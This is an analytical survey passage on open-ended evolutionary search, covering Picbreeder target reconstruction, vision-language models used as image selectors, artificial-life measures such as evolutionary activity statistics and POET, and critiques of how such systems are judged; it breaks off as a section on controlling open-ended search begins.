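A run succeeded if its best image scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley equate this threshold with an average error of 5.75%, which would be correct if the program didn't square the average. Because it does, an image in which every feature is off by nearly 14% would still pass. They also looked at the images that passed and considered them reasonable copies.

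Each target had 20 runs, with a population of 150 instead of 15 and a limit of 30,000 generations. The table compares the original Picbreeder images with the averages for the successful runs. It gives network size as the number of functions followed by the number of connections.

| Target | Original: generations | Original: network size | Successful runs | Runs: generations | Runs: network size |
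|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 and 5 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 and 7 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10 and 16 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 and 12 | None | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 and 75 | None | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 and 57 | None | – | – |

A full run evaluates 4.5 million images. The Skull's lineage took 74 generations of 15 images each, or about 1,100 in total. This comparison somewhat overstates the users' efficiency because it leaves out all the sessions that didn't lead to the Skull.

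The formula itself works when the search has little left to find. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for Simple, so evolution only had to find the five connection weights. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded, with a median of 135 generations.

When the search also had to find the wiring, even the networks that succeeded were larger than necessary. Networks for Simple had more than three times as many functions as the original and almost five times as many connections. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to selection for resemblance, which rewards any small addition that improves part of the picture, so the network becomes a patchwork.

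This is plausible, but some of the growth may reflect the length of the runs. Simple came from the first generation on Picbreeder, whereas the automated runs had thousands of generations to add nodes. Their networks also ended up about the same size whatever the target. The ten final networks that the paper shows for the Skull have 22 to 29 connections, compared with 57 in the original, so these failed runs had too little structure. Runs of the same length with random selection would help separate the two explanations.

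Network size doesn't fully explain which targets failed, either. The Warp has a smaller network than the Eye, and its user evolved it in only five generations, yet no run reproduced it.

### Why resemblance was deceptive

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to deception, in which increasing the score leads away from the steps needed to reach the goal. For example, a single user evolved the Eye in 12 generations, but the images from the first seven or so look nothing like an eye, so a search for resemblance would probably have discarded them. The one run that reproduced the Eye took 4,840 generations and went through images that already looked like the target.

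Woolley and Stanley argue that a better way of comparing images would make the problem worse, because it would penalise the essential early images more severely, but they didn't test other formulas. Comparing pixels has a weakness of its own, since moving a perfect eye a few pixels sideways lowers its score. Comparing embeddings would largely avoid this, but it would still give a crescent little credit for being a step towards a skull.

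The experiment doesn't show that other scores fail in the same way. A novelty score could reward the crescent for being new, and a model's rating could reward it for being a neat crescent. Both might lead to dull pictures, but for different reasons. The failed runs ended with low scores, so this wasn't a Goodhart failure.

It also doesn't show that people are better at reaching a chosen target. Visitors who came to Picbreeder with a specific picture in mind often found it frustrating, and Woolley and Stanley consider it virtually impossible even for a person to evolve the Skull again from scratch. The Skull is one of thousands of images that the site's lineages happened to end at. Woolley and Stanley suggest judging a search by whether it consistently produces interesting things, not by whether it can produce a particular one.

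Stanley turned to novelty search after Picbreeder (Quanta Magazine, 2019). *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combined novelty search with selection by people.

### Other ways to reach the same images

Later researchers had more success with Picbreeder images as targets. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) used a quality-diversity search, in which an image that doesn't yet resemble the target can survive in its own niche. They report that this matched the users' images far better than selection for resemblance alone.

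Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights together. In a 2025 study of how networks represent images, Kumar and colleagues used it to train a network to draw the Skull, and the copy looks identical to the original. They first had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the original wiring. Resemblance to the Skull is therefore not deceptive for every method, since whether a score misleads a search also depends on which steps the search can take.

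The trained copy has a very different internal structure from the evolved network. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Changing a single weight there can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes distort the picture in the trained copy. Both networks would get a nearly perfect resemblance score, but only the evolved one looks like a promising parent for further breeding.

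Picbreeder's users may have selected for this quality without knowing it. As *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* points out, people are unlikely to publish an image's descendants if breeding it produces no interesting changes.

However, training towards a target doesn't always produce a disorganised network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the Skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. They repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons drew clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

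To measure the effect, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. In networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods, no weights passed this test. With their own method, some did, though the result depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed between pictures. The tidiness of Picbreeder's networks may therefore be partly due to their wiring, as well as to the absence of a target.

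### Vision-language models in the users' place

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder in 2026 with vision-language models as the users. At the start of a session, the model sees 100 images from the archive, including top-rated, frequently branched and recent ones. It can branch one of them or start from random networks. It then selects parents from 15 images at a time over 20 generations and publishes one image with a title. Separate instances of the model rate the archive's images from 1 to 5.

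Most runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run had 2,000 sessions and produced one image per session, and the researchers repeated each setting with six random seeds. They fixed the session length because models that could choose when to stop published quickly, often with only a minor variation on an image they had already published.

The paper describes the models as working without explicit objectives, but in the instructions it prints, the goal is to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". This is much looser than a target image, since a model evolving a bird can switch to a car if the image starts to look like one. But it probably favours recognisable pictures over attractive abstract ones, while Picbreeder users were free to prefer either.

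### Four measures of an archive

Earle and colleagues wanted to measure what makes the human archive special. They used four measures, each of which describes a whole archive:

- Semantic recall measures how well the archive covers 1,824 nouns for things that a picture can show. For each noun, a program finds the image with the most similar embedding. (The paper describes adding up the distances, but its published values, for which higher is better, look more like average similarities.)
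- Visual coverage measures how varied the images look. A program chooses 100 representatives that are as far apart as possible in an embedding space, then finds the smallest radius within which every image has a representative.
- Semantic coverage is the same radius for one-sentence captions of the images, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes.
- Tree balance describes the archive's family tree. It is high if descendants divide evenly among the branches, and low if most of them come from a few favourite images.

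The second and third can be written as

*r* = max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> dist(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where the *x*<sub>*i*</sub> are the embeddings of all the images or captions and the *y*<sub>*j*</sub> are the 100 representatives.

In the default setting, the model receives the current 15 images and the previous step, makes every selection itself and has no assigned personality. Each of the other model settings changes one of these conditions.

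| Selector | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random selection | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 100% random actions | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
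| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the default setting, the model came close to people on semantic recall, but its archives were hardly more varied than the random ones. It also had the lowest tree balance, because it kept branching from the same few images.

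Random selection had the highest tree balance because choosing parents with equal probability spreads the descendants evenly. A higher value is therefore not necessarily better, and a search could maximise tree balance without using any information about the images.

### Near-duplicates, noise and memory

Default archives often contained dozens of trivial variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. Earle and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing the model's choice with a random action, with a fixed probability at each selection step. When the probability was 25%, both kinds of coverage rose and semantic recall held up, but the pictures were less sharp and refined.

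At 100%, the model only chose which images to branch and rated the results. Semantic recall fell to 0.082, slightly above the 0.080 for random selection, but a few recognisable forms still appeared. Choosing where to start can therefore steer a search a little, even if every later selection is random.

The model often published the same image repeatedly when it had no memory of previous steps. Showing it one previous step helped a great deal, but showing it ten reduced both semantic recall and variety, and several of the ten-step archives filled up with near-photographic soda cans seen from above. The researchers suspect that a model with a longer record of its own choices starts to reinforce them.

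Coverage recovered when the model could see the whole session. But this was also the only setting in which the model was instructed to explain how its publication differed from the most similar earlier one and not to publish anything redundant or boring. We can't tell how much of the recovery came from memory and how much from those instructions.

Earle and colleagues also measured semantic fidelity, the average similarity between each image and its closest noun. They point out that many copies of one clear image can raise the score. Models without memory scored highest, by refining whatever they were already working on.

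The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept selecting mushroom-like shapes. The smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two Qwen models collapsed into it completely. A newer model is therefore not always a better selector, though we can infer little from these results about models that weren't tested.

### A thousand personalities

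Picbreeder had many users with different tastes. To imitate this, Earle and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 personality traits, such as loving fractals or looking for the yellow of a lemon rind. Each session used one trait, drawn at random from a pool of 10, 100 or all 1,000.

With only ten personalities, each tended to settle in a separate part of the archive. One looking for terracotta red published many nearly identical red swatches. With 1,000 personalities, a model was less likely to find an image that matched its assigned taste among the 100 on offer, so it more often had to start from an unfamiliar one.

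The largest pool had a semantic coverage of 0.734, compared with 0.730 for people. The difference is well within the standard error of 0.013, so the two are effectively equal on this measure.

The pictures are less impressive, since between 10% and 20% of each archive consisted of dense, uninterpretable patterns, usually grey, which hardly appeared in the other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to images that other researchers had evolved to fool image classifiers. They suspect that a model playing a role readily interprets an abstract pattern as matching its assigned preference, so one pattern may fit many personalities.

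These patterns could account for much of the high semantic coverage. The captioning model has to write something about each of them, and its captions may differ widely if there is nothing definite to describe. Ten percent of a 2,000-image archive is 200 images, twice the number of representatives. If their captions were far enough apart, these patterns alone could determine the radius. Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same image several times to see whether the descriptions agree.

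None of the searches in these runs selected for semantic coverage. Among the settings the researchers tried, the one with the best semantic coverage also had the most meaningless images, so a researcher who chose settings by semantic coverage alone would have picked it.

### Limits of the comparison with people

People didn't rate any of the archives. Earle and colleagues themselves judged the human images to be more evocative and refined, and they call for user studies. The measures also rely on models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both selected the images and wrote the captions.

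To illustrate the difference, the researchers compare two lineages that ended in a car. In the human lineage on Picbreeder, the published images went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The model's lineage went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then the car. The researchers see bolder leaps in the human lineage, but one example of each is only suggestive evidence.

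The human results also come from a single archive, which a few people heavily influenced. By 2010, one user had published more than 2,500 of the roughly 7,500 images, and the ten most active users had published over half of the top-rated ones. A second Picbreeder with different users might well have scored differently.

The models' runs were short compared with the roughly 10,000 images in the surviving human data. A run of that size with full memory costs about $10,000, and Earle and colleagues had already spent around $150,000. Longer runs might produce more refined images or just more copies of the old ones.

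A skull evolved by one of the smaller Gemini models gave a more encouraging result. When the researchers changed its network's weights one at a time, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull. Unlike in the Skull that people evolved, they didn't find single weights that opened the mouth or closed an eye. The Gemini skull was also cruder to begin with, so the two networks aren't directly comparable.

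### Choosing between 3D forms in pairs

The artist William Latham and the mathematician Stephen Todd have evolved 3D forms on computers since the late 1980s, with Latham choosing which ones to breed. In *Evolution & Foundation* (Banarse, Todd and colleagues, 2026), they and two colleagues had Google's Gemini make the step-by-step choices. The team still chose the starting form, the settings, the instructions and the target, such as a chicken or a fly's head. They describe the artist's role as changing from gardener to system designer.

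Gemini was first shown up to 12 images at once and asked for the best, but it tended to pick the earliest. Rewording and rearranging the prompt helped, but some bias remained with more than two images, so Gemini was given pairs instead. In each generation, 16 forms compete in eight pairs, and the eight winners and one mutated copy of each make up the next generation. A run of 200 generations requires 1,600 comparisons, which take about three hours and cost about $24.

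Gemini's instructions were to choose the form that looks most like the target "or shows promise to evolve into" it. The second criterion at least allows for stepping stones, which Woolley and Stanley's formula did not. The instructions also included the number of generations remaining, because mutations became smaller towards the end. In the chicken runs, Gemini picked a rounded body early and later a red shape that it described as a comb.

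The search still got stuck, because a selector that recognises promising forms can keep choosing the same one. When the target was a diatom, a microscopic alga with a glassy shell, the forms often became spiky balls like sea urchins, which had the right symmetry but the wrong surface. Other runs settled on tight spirals like ammonites and never grew legs or heads.

To disturb such runs, a formula called PixelScore instead decided two of the eight contests in every twentieth generation. It takes the share of the image that each part of the form covers, raises each share to the power 0.2 and adds the results. One part that fills the image scores 1, while five parts that each cover a fifth of it together score about 3.6, so the formula favours forms with many visible parts. The traps persisted despite this.

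The starting form also mattered. A complicated form that had produced plenty of variety in Latham and Todd's earlier projects worked badly with Gemini, partly because useful mutations got lost among the other details. A simple stack of spheres worked better.

In a side experiment, an artist worked alongside Gemini and could override its choices or change the instructions during the run. Gemini scored 25 forms at a time from 0 to 1,000, and the top few became the suggested parents. The scores were very inconsistent. With the same images and prompt, one call might give scores of up to 500 and another might give nearly every form 0. The artist could correct such mistakes as they happened, and the team considered some of the results impressive, including a set of antlers. No outside viewers rated the forms from either experiment, so the evidence that sharing control improves them is the team's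 own impression.

### Soft robots and human choices

*An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) is a smaller study that compared a model's pairwise choices with those of people. It evolved simulated soft robots made of up to 49 square blocks, some of which expand and contract. A small version of Gemma 3 received four snapshots of each of two robots and chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly", among other descriptions. To rule out position bias, the program repeated each comparison with the robots in the opposite order and accepted only consistent answers.

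Each population of 30 evolved for 50 generations. The populations became much more uniform than under random selection, which shows that the model's preferences were consistent, though not that they were sensible. The model also preferred robots from the last generation to those from the first. For "adorably" and "solemnly", however, there were nearly as many draws as wins for the last generation, because the model's answer changed when the robots swapped places.

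The same word could lead to different results in different runs. Of the five "adorably" runs, three produced robots that walked on something like legs and two produced bouncing blobs.

Miyazaki and colleagues then had people make the selections for some of the descriptions. The participants found the task tiring and agreed with the model on only some pairs, but the robots they evolved were broadly similar in shape and movement to those evolved with the model. This can happen because an evolutionary run combines many choices, so a slight preference that people and the model share, such as one for leg-like shapes, can shape the whole population even if they disagree about many pairs.

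## Open-ended simulations and the measures used to judge them

In Picbreeder, a person or a model looks at the candidates and picks the parents. Some simulations have no such selector and no explicit fitness function. Their organisms survive and reproduce in a world set up by the experimenter, who hopes they will keep producing new and interesting forms, as life on Earth has. Researchers call this capacity open-endedness.

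### Selection by survival

The classic example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Its organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves within a shared memory. Ray wrote the first one by hand, and mutations came from copying errors. Evolution then produced parasites, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites, as Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) recount in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*.

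Selection in Tierra favours programs that leave more copies, even though nobody scores them. The experimenter influences selection through the rules for memory, processing time and death. For example, if every program gets the same processing time, a program half as long as another can copy itself about twice as often, but this advantage disappears if processing time is proportional to length.

In Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, users often reintroduce an explicit score by giving extra processing time to programs that compute logical functions the users have chosen. Alastair Channon's Geb stays closer to natural selection. Its organisms have small neural networks that control actions such as turning, killing and reproducing, and selection comes mainly from the other organisms, as Channon explains in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019).

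These simulations run without a score, but the experimenter still has to decide whether anything interesting happened. Tierra produced a burst of complex and diverse programs, then no further significant innovations, as Taylor notes in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020). Nobody can watch everything, since a single run of Geb can include 580 million births, which would take 92 years to view at five seconds each. Researchers have adopted the "ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions" as one definition of open-ended evolution, and they need a proxy for "interesting" to test a system against it automatically.

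The organisms' reproduction doesn't depend on this proxy, so they can't evolve to exploit it. But researchers who try many simulated worlds and publish the ones that score well are selecting for it themselves.

### Evolutionary activity statistics

The best-established measure comes from Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, who reasoned that if a component of an evolving system persists, it is probably useful. A component can be a gene, a whole genome or a species. The program takes snapshots of the population and calculates each component's activity,

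*a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = Σ<sub>τ≤*t*</sub> Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(τ),

where Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(τ) is 1 if component *i* exists at snapshot τ and 0 if it doesn't. A component that is absent at time *t* has an activity of 0. The system's total activity is the sum over all components.

Some components persist by luck, so the program also runs a "shadow" population. This has the same numbers of births and deaths and the same mutation rates as the real population, but organisms are chosen at random to reproduce and die. In the current version, described in Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), the shadow is reset to a copy of the real population after every snapshot. A component's normalised activity is the running total of Δ in the real run minus Δ in the shadow.

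The table shows an invented example with five snapshots.

| Gene | Present in real run | Present in shadow | Plain activity | Normalised activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain total is 12, but the normalised total is 5. Gene B has lasted as long as gene A but adds nothing to the normalised total, because it would also have survived under random selection.

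The other quantity, new activity, covers only components that have just become "adaptively significant", meaning that their normalised activity has risen above a threshold. Channon sets this threshold at the absolute value of the most negative normalised activity in the run. If that value is −1, the threshold is 1, and gene C passes it at the fifth snapshot. New activity is then C's activity of 2 divided by the number of genes present, 3, which gives 0.67.

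Channon classifies evolution as unbounded if new activity stays positive while the total and median normalised activity keep growing. Growth in the plain total is not enough, because that total can rise even when nothing new happens. If the population in the example froze after the fifth snapshot, its plain total would still rise by 3 at each snapshot and reach 3,012 after another thousand.

Some simple attempts to fool the test have failed. In 2005, Stout and Spector tried to get an unbounded classification from systems that seemed plainly unlifelike, including randomly drifting populations and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals, but none of them passed.

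But the test measures adaptive success. Channon counts an organism as an interesting new kind if it contains a new adaptively significant component, and acknowledges that this misses anything interesting that brings no advantage. An organism would get no credit for tracing a beautiful spiral as it moved, but a gene that made feeding slightly more efficient could count.

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, that someone has to choose the components in advance and that the choice is arbitrary. The count also misses when an old component acquires a new function.

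### Geb's unbounded evolution

Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test, as Channon reported in *Passing the ALife test* (2001). The typical run he describes lasted six million time steps, with at most 400 organisms alive at once. His components were parts of the genetic rules that build an organism's neural network, excluding rules the organism never uses. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive.

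In two of the 20 runs, the population almost died out. In a third, a mutation left the only species turning on the spot and trying to kill, without reproducing. When Channon added a few organisms from any other run, these quickly took over. He attributes all three failures to the small populations.

Channon did not treat the result as conclusive. The shadow in that version never reset, so it eventually stopped being a fair comparison. The test also used mean activity, which can grow forever if a single gene never disappears. When he calculated the normalised median instead, it appeared bounded. He therefore developed the resetting shadow, and Geb also passed the revised test. According to his 2024 paper, no other self-contained artificial system has done so.

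However, it is hard to see what Geb's organisms have achieved. Channon says Geb has "poor behavioral transparency", because watching the organisms becomes less and less practical after the early stages. The evidence that Geb is open-ended is therefore mainly statistical. Channon sees a major goal for the field in building a system whose progress people can watch, partly because watching might reveal a flaw in the test.

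Geb's complexity also grows very slowly. Channon found that the number of genes an organism uses grows only logarithmically with the maximum population size and the maximum neural network size. By his estimate, even a population of 6.4 quadrillion would produce organisms with at most 53 active genes, compared with about 20,000 protein-coding genes in a nematode worm. Evolution can therefore count as unbounded and still be far too slow to produce anything as complex as a worm.

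### Simple systems that meet the criteria

Other definitions are easier to satisfy. According to Channon's 2001 paper, Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unbounded growth in a measure of complexity, then showed that a trivial system meets this definition.

In 2019, Arend Hintze built a deliberately simple model that he said met all the requirements researchers had proposed for open-endedness. As Taylor describes it, each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a genome made of the instructions left, right and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, but a square is worth less as more agents cross it. This is an explicit fitness function, although the score it gives an agent depends on the rest of the population.

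The compressed size of the genomes grew exponentially, and so did the difference between genomes from separate runs. An instruction with three options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 (about 1.58) bits, so the compressed size can grow exponentially only if the genome length does, and the agents were evolving longer and longer walks. Hintze found their behaviour underwhelming and concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity.

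Taylor disputes that the model meets all the requirements, and argues that evolving complex agents is a different goal from sustaining innovation. He distinguishes exploring a fixed space of possibilities from discovering something that opens up a larger one. Hintze's agents can only explore, because each gene directly specifies a turn or a step, so even an agent with a very long genome can only walk. In a world with simulated physics, by contrast, the same body part might be a leg in one creature and a weapon in another.

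This convincingly explains why the walks are dull. But it is hard to turn into a score, because someone still has to decide whether a discovery has enlarged the space of possibilities or is more of the same. In *Beyond Open-Endedness*, Lehman and Stanley (2012) suggest treating impressiveness as a separate quality, which may help distinguish between systems that all count as open-ended.

### Challenges created and solved in POET

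POET, a program from 2019, evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them. It mutates existing courses, keeps the ones that are new and suitably difficult, and trains an agent on each. It sometimes transfers agents between courses. An agent may learn a skill on one course that helps it on another, so POET can solve courses on which direct training fails.

POET's developers later measured its progress by counting the courses that a run creates and eventually solves, excluding any that were too easy or too hard when they first appeared. Generating random terrain can't raise this count by itself, because an agent has to cross the terrain.

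The count never falls, so the useful information is whether it keeps rising. But two courses can both count even if a viewer finds them nearly identical, for example if one has a slightly wider gap. OMNI-EPIC's version of the count therefore adds a foundation model's rating of interestingness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that POET stops making progress once its agents can solve every course its terrain settings can produce.

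### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a definition that applies to any system, whether or not it evolves. The system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as pictures, organisms or ways of playing a game. An observer who has seen the artefacts up to time *t* tries to predict the one at a later time *T*, and ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the prediction error, or loss. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

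- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later time *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In other words, if the observer's knowledge stays fixed, some later artefact will always be harder to predict, but any given artefact always becomes easier to predict as the observer sees more of the sequence. ASAL's open-endedness score has nothing that corresponds to learnability.

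The definition excludes the noisy television. Once the observer has learned the overall statistics of the static, no later frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static does not meet the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching the television to random, unrelated channels, the observer may keep seeing new things, but the sequence is not learnable because earlier channels don't help to predict later ones.

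However, a very simple system can still pass, such as a counter that goes up or down by one with each toss of a fair coin. The best prediction of its value after n more tosses is its current value, and the expected squared error is n.

| Last toss seen | Error for toss 10 | Error for toss 20 | Error for toss 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 21 |

The counter is novel because the errors grow along each row, and learnable because they shrink down each column. It meets both conditions forever, although most people would soon lose interest in it.

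Hughes and colleagues can answer this by pointing to the choice of loss. In their definition, the interesting features of an artefact are those the observer chooses to learn about, and an observer who doesn't care about the counter would use a loss that ignores its value. This deals with the example, but it means that we need an account of what is interesting before we can apply the definition. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artefacts and make up a more rewarding sequence.

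The definition does make it easier to say for whom and for how long a system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that trains on tasks drawn from about 25 billion variations in a simulated 3D world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a horizon of one month.

### Whether any measure can detect open-endedness

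Stepney and Hickinbotham argued in 2024 that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, because any measure depends on a model of what the system can do, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. They studied eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulation in which strings of symbols act as programs and react with one another. The strings evolved several defences against parasites, and Stepney and Hickinbotham had to develop new measures to analyse some of these defences. They concluded that researchers should focus on the mechanisms behind open-endedness.

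Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree, and their definition offers the best reply to the objection, though only a partial one. Their observer keeps learning, so the measure doesn't depend on a list of components drawn up at the start. If the system begins to produce a new kind of thing, the observer can learn to predict that too. But the loss stays fixed, so an innovation that doesn't affect the loss will go unnoticed.

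An incomplete measure can still help reject candidates. The first step of Channon's procedure uses only a record of when each component existed, so nobody has to anticipate every possible innovation. A system fails the test if its total activity levels off. This result applies only to the recorded components, since organisms might develop new behaviour with the same genes.

In practice, the two sides are fairly close. Stepney and Hickinbotham also recommend starting with general measures before designing ones for the particular system. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) agree that both kinds are needed in their *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*. In their work on Lenia, Lorantos and Spector acknowledge the dispute over definitions but treat their scores as a practical step.

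López-Díaz and colleagues agree with Stepney and Hickinbotham about mechanisms, but they also introduce a score, Ω. Ω is high when a system keeps entering different repeating cycles and stays in each for a while, and zero when it settles into one cycle or never repeats anything. They don't think Ω is enough to decide whether a system is open-ended, partly because their implementation fixes the variables in advance and can't detect a change in which variables matter.

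### An AI anthropologist

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid world inhabited by language models, including GPT-5.1. They have to gather energy to survive, and they can talk, reproduce and write texts that remain on the grid after they die. Later agents can read and revise these texts, so a population can build on earlier work even though the models never change.

The judge, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, also uses language models. It reads the logs, labels the agents' behaviour, analyses groups and the ancestry of texts, and produces statistics and written reports. According to *TerraLingua*, these show cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and branching families of texts.

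The AI Anthropologist has no influence on the world, so the agents can't evolve to exploit its judgements. This differs from OMNI, where the model's judgements decide what an agent trains on next. The AI Anthropologist's mistakes still matter, though. A language model that reads texts by other language models may call a document a "constitution" when a person would notice that nobody follows it. Asking people to label a random sample of the same logs would help reveal such mistakes.

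### Petri dish worlds

*Evolving Many Worlds* uses a judge that does control the search. Its method, PBT-NCA, evolves 30 worlds at once. In each world, several small neural networks (three or seven in the runs shown) compete for territory on a grid. Each cell stores attack and defence values that determine how much influence each network has there. A network dies out in a cell if its share of the influence falls below 0.4, so a cell can hold at most two networks. The networks train during the simulation to occupy as much of the grid as possible.

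Left alone, such worlds often freeze, turn to noise or fall to a single network. PBT-NCA therefore periodically replaces its lowest-scoring worlds with altered copies of the highest scorers. A world's score is the sum of two parts:

- Archive novelty is the novelty-search score with *k* = 8. A world's description consists of statistics such as how much territory each network holds and how often cells change hands. With seven networks, it has 26 numbers.
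- Visual diversity compares the world's frames with those of the other 29 worlds at the same moment, using embeddings from DINOv2. The program takes the median distance and averages it over time.

The researchers describe worlds with regular waves, clusters that spread like spores, and shapes that move around while keeping a stable boundary. They also say that the method penalises dead worlds, but the formula penalises them only for being common or familiar. If 29 worlds were lively and one was blank, the blank one could have the highest visual diversity in the population. The archive would eventually reduce its advantage, but neither part of the score rewards a world for being lively.

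Both parts influence which worlds survive, so a high score can't serve as independent evidence that a world is interesting.

### Hash Chemistry

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models in which the score has no meaning. A hash function converts a pattern of any size into an arbitrary but fixed number. In the latest version, patterns are connected groups of cells on a grid. The program picks two patterns and copies the one with the higher number over the other, with some mutation.

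Larger patterns have an advantage because there are more of them. With 1,000 types of cell, there are 1,000 possible one-cell patterns but a million ways to fill two neighbouring cells. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 averages about 0.999, and the best of a million about 0.999999. Evolution can therefore always find a better score by moving to larger patterns.

The average score rises, then falls once the grid gets crowded and patterns start to interfere with one another. Which patterns survive then depends on their neighbours as well as the hash. Horiguchi and Sayama see this as evidence that actual fitness has separated from the score, as they intended.

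The experiment covered 60 combinations of two settings, with 30 runs of 2,000 steps for each. One setting limited how far apart competing patterns could be. The other set the probability that the two patterns were scored jointly, which made each one's success depend on the other. The results were judged by the number of runs in which a population grew, the average size of self-copying patterns, and the number of different types. Limiting the distance helped patterns grow larger. Joint scoring in about 40% of contests produced the most types, while joint scoring in every contest kept the patterns small.

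These counts are easy to check, but a higher value is not always more interesting. The program chooses competitors by picking occupied cells at random, so a 50-cell pattern is ten times as likely to be chosen as a 5-cell one. In much larger spaces, this can lead to runaway growth in which huge patterns take over. This happened in one run of the main experiment, which Horiguchi and Sayama excluded from the analysis. That run would presumably have scored very high on their measure of size, so they were relying on a judgement about which growth is worthwhile, which the measure did not include.

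### Evolution after the fitness function is removed

In a June 2026 forum report, the developer of a system called Genesis described removing the fitness function during a run. The agents start under ordinary selection and later only have to survive in a world with limited resources, where longer and more complex genomes take more resources to maintain. Of 12 runs of 10,000 generations each, seven kept evolving and five collapsed.

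Genesis still has something very like a fitness function. After the change, the program uses Pareto selection, as Auerbach did for images, on computed scores for survivability, resource efficiency and the stability of interactions. These scores determine selection, though the program never combines them into a single number.

An archive also stores varied genomes, reintroduces them when diversity falls and removes lineages that become too dominant. This rewards rarity, much as novelty search does. Another mechanism relaxes the constraints when the population is dying and tightens them when genomes grow too long. These mechanisms change which agents leave descendants, although the developer argues that they only keep evolution possible and don't direct it. Without them, more than 90% of runs failed.

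The tightening constraints may also explain why complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 in all seven successful runs. The developer suggests that the genetic code, the fixed form of the constraints or the selection criteria could be responsible. If the program tightens the constraints whenever genomes grow too long, one would expect complexity to level off. Changing the genome length at which they tighten would show whether the plateau moves with it.

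The evidence is thin. With seven successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The report divides the failures into 42.9%, 28.6% and 28.6%, which fits seven failures but not five. "Kept evolving" means only that new genetic changes continued to persist, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would find the agents interesting.

### Control of open-ended search

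Ecoffet and colleagues explain why such systems may be harder to control than a search with a stated goal. They distinguish three levels:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, including that the system does no harm.
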